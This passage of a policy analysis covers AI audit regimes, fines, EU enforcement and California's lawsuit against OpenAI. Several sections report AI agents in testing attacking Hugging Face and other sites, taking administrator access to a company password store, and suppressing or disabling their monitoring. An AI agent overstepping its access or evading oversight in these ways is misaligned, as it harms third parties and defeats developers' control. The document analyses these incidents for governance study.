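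Large developers would hire an outside firm each year to check compliance with their own frameworks. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Very large developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions are adequate, including precautions for models that only their own staff use. The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so that the developer could not negotiate the findings before the government saw them. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy.

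California's AB 1 would have the state assign "embedded evaluators" to work inside large developers, so those developers could not choose their own auditors. The bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan explains, and an evaluator on the premises is more likely to notice an unreported incident.

| Design | Must developers have an auditor? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who approves auditors? | Status in December 2026 |
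|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large developers | The developer | No licensing body | Signed 6 July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Left to developers | Government Operations Agency | Signed September 2026; designation due by 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, large developers | The developer, among licensed IVOs | CAISI | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, with an IVO only for very large developers | The developer | Under Secretary of Commerce, for IVOs | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
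| California AB 1 | Yes, large developers | The state | The state | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act has the most explicit standard of adequacy. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and carries a 2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. An auditor trained in computer security has no special skill at estimating the benefits or the risk, and the people who would suffer the disaster may not be the ones who receive the benefits.

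### How much confidence an audit justifies

Two auditors can both report "no serious problems" after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can judge how much confidence an audit justifies.

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Current practice reaches this level at best. At level 2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. Auditors at level 3 would take still less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say nobody can yet perform an audit at level 3 or 4.

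If a developer says its agents cannot reach the internet during tests, a level 1 auditor might try to break out of a test environment that the company set up, and accept the company's assurance that its other environments are the same. At level 2, the auditor could interview engineers, read internal logs and find out whether another team runs agents with weaker barriers. At level 4, the auditor would also have to verify that nobody had falsified the logs or hidden a team.

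The levels would stop a company from presenting a brief check as a thorough one. But they measure only the depth of the investigation, so an excellent level 2 audit can still reveal that a company is dangerous. A favourable finding also goes out of date, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Under the FRONTIER Act's version of this rule, an IVO has seven days to file a new report after deciding that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

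Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from compulsory audits. This is a reason for some caution about how many audits they recommend, but it gives much less reason to doubt their admission that the two highest levels are out of reach.

### Who should pay the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, much as AI developers will in Illinois. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked on with the regulator.

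The researchers left 240 of the trial's 473 plants under the old system. For the other 233, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team went back to a sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit, regardless of a plant's actual emissions. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator later adopted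 random assignment of auditors.

The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central fund or the repeat checks. But it is strong evidence that auditors tell customers what they want to hear, and that a regulator can change this without replacing the auditors.

AI auditors face almost the same conflict of interest, and if anything theirs is worse. A Gujarati auditor who lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others, while an AI auditor who offends one leading developer may lose a large part of the market. Even a scrupulous investigator can need the company's help. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators used a model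 from the same family as the attackers. METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, but an investigator with less standing might have hesitated to offend the company that supplied its tools.

The measurements are harder to carry over to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit, but AI evaluation has no agreed limit, and two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. Repeat checks would work best on plain facts, such as whether the developer ran the tests it reported, whether monitoring was switched on, and whether others can reproduce a published score. Random assignment is also somewhat less effective with perhaps three qualified auditors and five developers, since each auditor would soon be assigned the same developer again.

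The auditors in Gujarat mostly knew the truth, or could easily have measured it, but reported something else. An AI auditor, by contrast, may sincerely miss a danger that nobody knows how to detect, and no payment scheme will fix that. The Gujarat plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could shut them down.

An AI scheme based on the Gujarat model would have developers pay a fee into a public fund. The state would assign each developer an auditor for a fixed term and pay a second team to repeat a random sample of the auditor's work. AB 1 would also have the state assign evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would allow repeat checks, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. The Act would also revoke an IVO's licence if a developer it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless the IVO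 had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give IVOs a reason to be strict, although developers would still choose their own IVO.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Each site normally has at least two inspectors. They work at the plant every day, watch repairs and tests, read the operators' logs and can go almost anywhere without an escort. Federal rules require the company to give them office space and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way.

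Inspectors are federal employees and may not own shares in nuclear companies. The NRC has traditionally moved them to another site after at most seven years, before friendships with the staff can affect their judgement. The industry pays for most of this oversight through fees to the NRC, but a plant cannot choose its inspector or cut the inspector's salary. Companies can therefore pay for their own oversight without compromising its independence, as long as they pay through a third party.

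The constant presence of inspectors did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised cooling water. Filters in the building had been clogging with rust and boric acid for years, but the inspectors had not traced the deposits to their source. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also let the plant run for several weeks past the date by which it first wanted an inspection. Its inspector general found that the NRC had made that decision largely to spare the owner expense, a conclusion the NRC's chairman rejected.

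An evaluator inside an AI company would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector in one way, because AI developers mostly write their own rules, while a nuclear inspector can check a pump against detailed technical specifications in the plant's licence. But the evaluator's job would also be easier because so much of the evidence is digital. An account that can search the monitoring logs at any hour, without the developer knowing which ones the evaluator is reading, would work like an unannounced visit and matters more than being in the building.

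### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

An inspector inside a company may also be its employee. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and the law has long allowed it to delegate some of the work. In 2009 Boeing joined a scheme under which it selected its own employees to check designs on the FAA's behalf. By the late 2010s the unit that did this work had about 1,500 Boeing staff, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

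Boeing's 737 MAX had a new flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. It did so on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

An investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that they passed it on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in their unit said they had experienced undue pressure.

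These people had expert knowledge of the aircraft and access to everything, which outside auditors usually lack. But Boeing decided their pay and promotions, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to ask the right questions. Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must now approve each member of such a unit, and companies can face penalties for interfering with their work.

AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models and send officials a summary. The Boeing case shows that a regulator needs enough experts to question what the company's staff report, and needs to hear directly from the people who ran the tests. Companies still have reason to test their own products, since nobody knows a product better than the people who built it.

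### Too few auditors

Critics doubt that anyone can audit frontier AI well. In *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, Albergotti (September 2026) wrote that AI oversight might be impossible and too expensive, and that laws like SB 813 go out of date almost immediately. Even Fathom, an organisation that wants to build up the profession, calls the field young in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Three people needed six days at OpenAI to investigate a single incident. Continuous checks on several companies would need far more people, and anyone qualified could probably earn more at a developer.

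There are few developers, though, so the profession would not have to be large to cover them. The FRONTIER Act also allows time for it to grow. Developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the government had licensed the first one able to take on a client. IVOs could subcontract specialist work but would remain responsible for it. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

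Strict independence rules make the shortage of qualified auditors worse. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, but former employees are among the few who know how a frontier developer works. A legislature could start with a short waiting period and lengthen it as more auditors qualify. Licensing weak auditors to fill the gap would be riskier, because a reassuring report from someone who cannot find problems may be worse than no report.

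### Leaks of secrets

Every auditor with access to a developer's systems is another person who could leak its trade secrets or help a foreign government steal a model. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hackers hired to test their security. They suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

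This argument is convincing for documents but less so for model weights, which are far more valuable to a thief than a set of accounts. But an auditor rarely needs a copy of the weights, because running tests on the developer's own computers is usually enough.

Confidentiality rules can also be too strict. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could forbid the auditor in its yearly compliance audit to copy documents or take notes, which would make it hard to prove later what the auditor had seen. The act's rules for IVOs are better, because security rules for them must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe in its report any important limit on its access. The version of California's AB 1405 described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analysis let auditors disclose confidential information to answer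 a regulator's official inquiry or to consult another enrolled auditor.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

Bullock mainly criticises the federal draft's audit system for not clearly requiring developers to fix what auditors find. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or for refusing access to records, but a company that met both requirements might be free to ignore the auditor's recommendations.

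Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that receives an IVO's report on 1 June must tell the IVO by 15 June what it has done or intends to do in response. The IVO then has up to seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the Under Secretary must receive the key findings and the opinion by 1 July. A developer that misses its deadlines or misrepresents its response can owe up to $1 million a day. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

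The act leaves a gap between these two cases. If a developer replied on time that it planned only minor changes, and the IVO called them inadequate, the act itself would not penalise the developer for leaving the fault in place. The act does require the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. But Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that claim major powers from general wording, so Congress would do better to put the duty in the statute.

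Under AB 1, an embedded evaluator's warning could give California's Office of Emergency Services grounds for an emergency order. But many audit findings concern weaknesses that are not yet emergencies, such as a monitoring system that misses one agent in ten.

Legislators could make it a violation to miss a deadline for repairing such a weakness. The developer would need a way to challenge the finding, because otherwise a private auditor's opinion would have the force of law. A short appeal to the agency that licensed the auditor would work, provided the agency had enough engineers to decide which side was right.

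## Fines and lawsuits brought by public authorities

An auditor's warning changes what a company does only if ignoring it carries a penalty, and legislators usually choose a fine. A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if p × F ≥ G, where p is the probability of having to pay the fine, F is the size of the fine and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

### What a $1 million fine can deter

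Suppose a developer skips a risk assessment that its safety framework promises, releases a model two weeks early and makes an extra $50 million in profit. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so even if a fine were certain, the company would still gain $49 million. But a fine requires that someone notice the breach, the attorney general decide to sue, and a court agree. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of a fine is 12.5% and the expected fine is $125,000.

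OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported in November. At that rate, almost $110 million a day, the company takes in the maximum fine for one violation about every 13 minutes.

The EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, and 3% of that is $1.5 billion. The law counts turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum is lower for a company that grows this fast. If the fine were $1.5 billion, a probability of just over 3% of having to pay it would cancel the $50 million gain. But fines must be proportionate, and the Commission would be very unlikely to impose the maximum for one skipped assessment. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the probability would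 have to be one in three to cancel the gain.

Revenue is different from profit, and OpenAI reportedly made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. Investors who cover losses of that size would notice a fine of $1.5 billion but not one of $1 million. Such a company also gains from a breach less through this year's earnings than through a lead over its rivals, which is hard to value.

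Companies also fear bad publicity, and there is good evidence that it improves compliance. The American workplace safety regulator used to issue press releases only about fines above a certain size, so the economist Matthew Johnson could compare what happened on either side of the cut-off. In a 2020 paper, he estimated that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 extra inspections would have. AI developers may be less sensitive to bad publicity, since they already get a great deal of it and still attract customers.

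Court orders can deter too, because breaking one is a separate offence. Facebook paid no fine when it settled privacy charges with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2012, but it accepted an order on its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking that order. Its shares rose when the figure leaked, which suggests that investors had expected worse.

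### Who can impose fines, and how large they are

| Law or bill | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
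| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year on fines |
| SB 27 (California) | Attorney general | Per violation per day, the greater of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill leaves blank | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four punishable breaches: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about their risks, but the section sets no penalty if they don't. The fine must reflect the severity of the violation, but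 the section doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company that omits one assessment from three model releases might owe for one violation or three.

South Korea's fine is too small to be much of a deterrent by itself. The ministry also can't fine a developer directly for neglecting the safety duties for the most powerful systems. It must first order the developer to comply, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The order therefore matters more than the fine, provided the ministry is willing to issue one.

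AB 1 has separate sections on compliance, emergency shutdowns and penalties. Mowshowitz sums it up as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The evaluators could deter violations more than a higher maximum fine would, because they make the state more likely to detect them. Raising a $1 million fine tenfold would have little effect if the chance of detection stayed near zero.

A turnover-based fine, like the EU's, grows with the company and so keeps pace with the gains from a breach. The EU's €15 million alternative applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, which covers well-funded laboratories that have little to sell yet. The objection to very large fines is that companies respond by promising and disclosing less. This is a real drawback in California, where the developer drafts the standard, and a smaller one in Europe, because the AI Act imposes the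 duties directly.

### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit.

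The Office has strong powers on paper. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that the Office can demand documents and information, evaluate models, obtain access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, wanted the Office to use these powers more actively and complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

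The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision until then as "very cooperative". The Office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and it asked those with systemic-risk models extra questions about their safety duties. It also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers, and complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model.

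In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about its agents' attack on RubyGems, a repository of software code. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Office knew about the attack and was in contact with OpenAI.

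Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced in October that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

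By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that it could open formal investigations before the end of the month. So after four months the Office had asked questions but had not begun a formal case against either company.

That isn't slow by the Commission's standards. In December 2023 it opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X, and it fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a fine for the Hugging Face attack would come at the end of 2028. By then the models involved would be long out of use, and their developer might be many times larger.

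Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. OpenAI can invoke the Act's exclusion for research models because its agents ran on experimental versions. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, before and after release. The safety duties therefore probably apply to an experimental version if it came from the same run as a model already on sale in Europe. OpenAI has the better argument if the version came from a new run.

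The Commission can also fine a company for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to an information request. Such a case may be easier to bring, because the Commission can prove it with only the answer and the facts that the company left out.

### The Midas Project's allegation

No court has tested SB 53's penalties in this way, though a private watchdog has accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger OpenAI would assign a risk tier from one to three and take precautions to match.

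In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview (released in June), GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September) gave no tier for any of the four dangers. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that companies may choose their own rules but then "have to follow through".

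OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal document, the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. It called this framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where the older framework covers much the same risk under another name. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments its framework calls for. No court or official has found a violation, and the Midas Project cannot itself sue for the penalty.

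If the attorney general sued and won, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Counting each missing tier separately would bring the total to twelve violations and the maximum to $12 million, which OpenAI takes in within three hours. The allegation is possible only because OpenAI promised something specific. The Midas Project would have had much less to check if OpenAI's framework had as little detail as xAI's.

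### The facts alleged in *People v. OpenAI*

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI, but over its agents' attacks and on different legal grounds. His office opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls.

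The California Attorney General's central allegation is that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. The Attorney General claims that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively and built safeguards into the versions it released, but deliberately left out or removed those safeguards during training and experiments. Meanwhile, OpenAI allegedly told the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. The Attorney General also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its security was too weak.

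*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint also lists earlier incidents at RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents took data from Australian government websites, and some reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores the company's passwords and keys. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's report from early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

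The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, one weakness of using general law to inspect companies is that the attorney general would have to ask a judge to enforce the subpoenas, whereas the European Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem all the leading developers had found in their own models, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

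Similar incidents at rival companies are no legal defence, but the reply points to a drawback of the lawsuit. Much of the case rests on facts that OpenAI itself disclosed, including its admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. Other developers may conclude that they are safer from lawsuits if they monitor their agents less closely and publish less. A law that required every developer to monitor its agents and report such incidents would remove the advantage of doing so.

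The suit is at an early stage, and none of its allegations has yet gone to trial. Bonta defended it in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### The two legal claims

The suit relies first on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Courts often judge whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state need not prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone relied on what it said.

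The deception claim is the more conventional part of the case. OpenAI might argue that statements about its research environment were not sales talk, but California's highest court rejected a similar argument from Nike in 2002. Nike had used press releases and letters to answer criticism of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that such statements could be commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is misleading. Bonta must still show that OpenAI made factual claims, such as that it monitored its tests constantly, rather than merely expressing confidence in its methods.

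The maximum penalty under this law is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum is $200,000. If each time a misleading statement reached someone in California is a violation, a million readers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. Courts have counted in the second way. In 2020 a San Diego judge found that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The judge counted 275,195 violations under this law and a related one on false advertising, and charged $1,250 for each, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court upheld about $302 million of it.

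The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that officials used against people who blocked roads or polluted rivers. In California a nuisance is anything that injures health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state must prove that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it. The remedy is abatement, an order to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal.

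California is seeking abatement, an injunction (a court order on future conduct), the civil penalties and the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices. The nuisance claim matters most for the abatement and the injunction. A judge who found only deception might let OpenAI continue testing as before if it described its methods accurately. A finding that the testing was a nuisance or an "unfair" practice would apply to the testing itself.

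### Why a state with an AI law sued under general law

California had a weak case against OpenAI under SB 53. The state had already said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold for reporting, and the act does not directly require developers to contain or monitor agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta could have sued for up to $1 million per violation if OpenAI had broken a promise in its published framework. But the penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, not for orders requiring a company to change how it tests its models or give up its profits.

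General law offers wider remedies than frontier AI laws and doesn't depend on a compute threshold, a list of catastrophic risks or a published framework. States that have no frontier AI law can also use it. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 on ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General relies on a general power to enforce consumer law and the common law in the public interest.

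Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed coordinated but separate suits on 14 October. Boone writes that these suits allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. Because they concern a product on sale, they are closer to ordinary consumer protection than California's complaint, which concerns what happened inside a test.

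The drawback of general law is that a company can't look up in advance what it requires. An engineer can't tell from "unreasonable interference" how many agents one person may supervise, or how soon the company must detect an escape. OpenAI will learn what the standard was only after a judge applies it to tests that finished months or years earlier. That is unfair to a company that tried to behave well, and the ruling is of limited use to its competitors, who have to guess how far it extends to their own methods.

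Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but it is harder for them. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofit organisations joined in November, seeks an injunction in a San Francisco court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Since 2004 private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. They also cannot collect civil penalties.

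### Lead paint and opioids

In 2000 Santa Clara County in California brought a nuisance claim against companies that had made lead paint, which poisons children who swallow its dust or flakes. Other cities and counties joined the suit. After a trial in 2013, a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe. An appeals court upheld the finding of nuisance in 2017 but limited it to houses built before 1951, which cut the fund to about $409 million. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

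The appeals court held the companies liable based on evidence that they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, not simply for making or selling paint.

In November 2021, Oklahoma's highest court reversed a trial judge's order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million for its part in the state's opioid epidemic. The court reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a right that the public holds in common, that a manufacturer does not control its product after the sale, and that the state's theory could make companies liable for their products forever.

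A San Francisco trial judge has to follow the California precedent and may ignore Oklahoma's, but OpenAI's lawyers will surely borrow the Oklahoma court's reasoning. That reasoning doesn't help them on the question of control, because OpenAI never sold the experimental agents and they ran on computers that it owned or rented. In this respect OpenAI is more like a factory that leaks fumes than a drug company whose pills change hands several times. The allegation that OpenAI knew of the danger and removed safeguards also resembles the knowing conduct that decided the lead paint case.

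The public right that the agents violated is harder to identify. Breaking into one company's servers wrongs that company, which can sue for itself, and the Oklahoma court was wary of treating many private injuries as a public one. California's best reply is that many people depend on some of the targets. Much software uses code from RubyGems, so an attack there can endanger people who have no connection to OpenAI.

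An abatement order will also be difficult to get. Lead paint stays on the walls until someone removes it, but the Hugging Face attack ended in July, so California will have to show that the danger continues. It cites the other incidents and OpenAI's work on more capable models. OpenAI can answer that it has since strengthened its safeguards. The judge may well have to decide whether the new safeguards work, with the two sides' experts disagreeing and the company holding most of the evidence.

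OpenAI can also argue that its testing was reasonable because it was useful. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and safety laws call for developers to carry out such evaluations. A ruling that treated testing itself as a nuisance would punish a company for trying to find out what its models could do. The state can avoid this problem by challenging only the weak barriers and poor monitoring, which are the focus of most of the complaint.

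California's nuisance claim is therefore plausible but untested, and its deception claim is more likely to succeed. If the state wins an injunction, the judge will have to write something close to a containment rule, specifying which tests someone must watch, which connections to block and how soon to report an escape. The order must be precise enough for OpenAI to know when it is in breach. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the penalty for a continuing breach of an injunction is up to $6,000 per day, or about $2.2 million a year, though a judge can also punish the breach as contempt of court. The order would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors could keep testing as they do now until someone sued them or the legislature acted.

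## Licences, approval before release and emergency stop orders

A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until the person who wants to carry it out has shown an authority that it is safe enough. The applicant therefore bears the burden of proof, and unclear evidence leads to a refusal. The requirement applies to everyone before they act, whereas a fine punishes a company for something it has already done and an injunction stops one defendant from doing it again.

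That burden matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a product is. A licensing law keeps such a product off the market, which a law based on fines does not do.

### How the United States approves a medicine

A drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice, first to test a drug on people and then to sell it. Before the first trial, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and waits 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. Trials then usually go through three phases, growing from a few dozen volunteers to several thousand patients.

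When the company applies to sell the drug, it must provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug works, along with adequate tests of its safety. FDA staff re-analyse the trial data. They aim to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, or six if the drug promises a major improvement. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing the application's shortcomings.

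When the FDA approves a drug, it must agree to the wording of the label, and it can require further studies or restrict the drug to certified pharmacies.

Withdrawing an approval is harder than refusing one, because the company can demand a hearing. In 2011 the FDA provisionally approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. A larger trial in 2019 found that it did not work. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the company contested it, and the approval lasted until April 2023. If a drug is an imminent hazard, the secretary of health can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards. This power has been used only once, in 1977, for the diabetes drug phenformin.

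### How a nuclear plant gets its licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a nuclear plant's design, site, operator and emergency plans before construction, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing. The company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in its licence. A first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can suspend or revoke it.

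The legal standard, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", contains no number, but the NRC has had numerical goals since 1986. One is that a plant's accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death. The NRC also uses a benchmark of one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year of serious damage to the core. With about 94 American reactors, that would mean roughly one such accident a century.

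A medicine needs approval before it reaches patients, but a reactor needs permission before anyone builds it. AI is like a reactor in this respect because it can cause harm before release. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a licence that covered only a model's release would not have prevented it.

### The measure of safety that AI lacks

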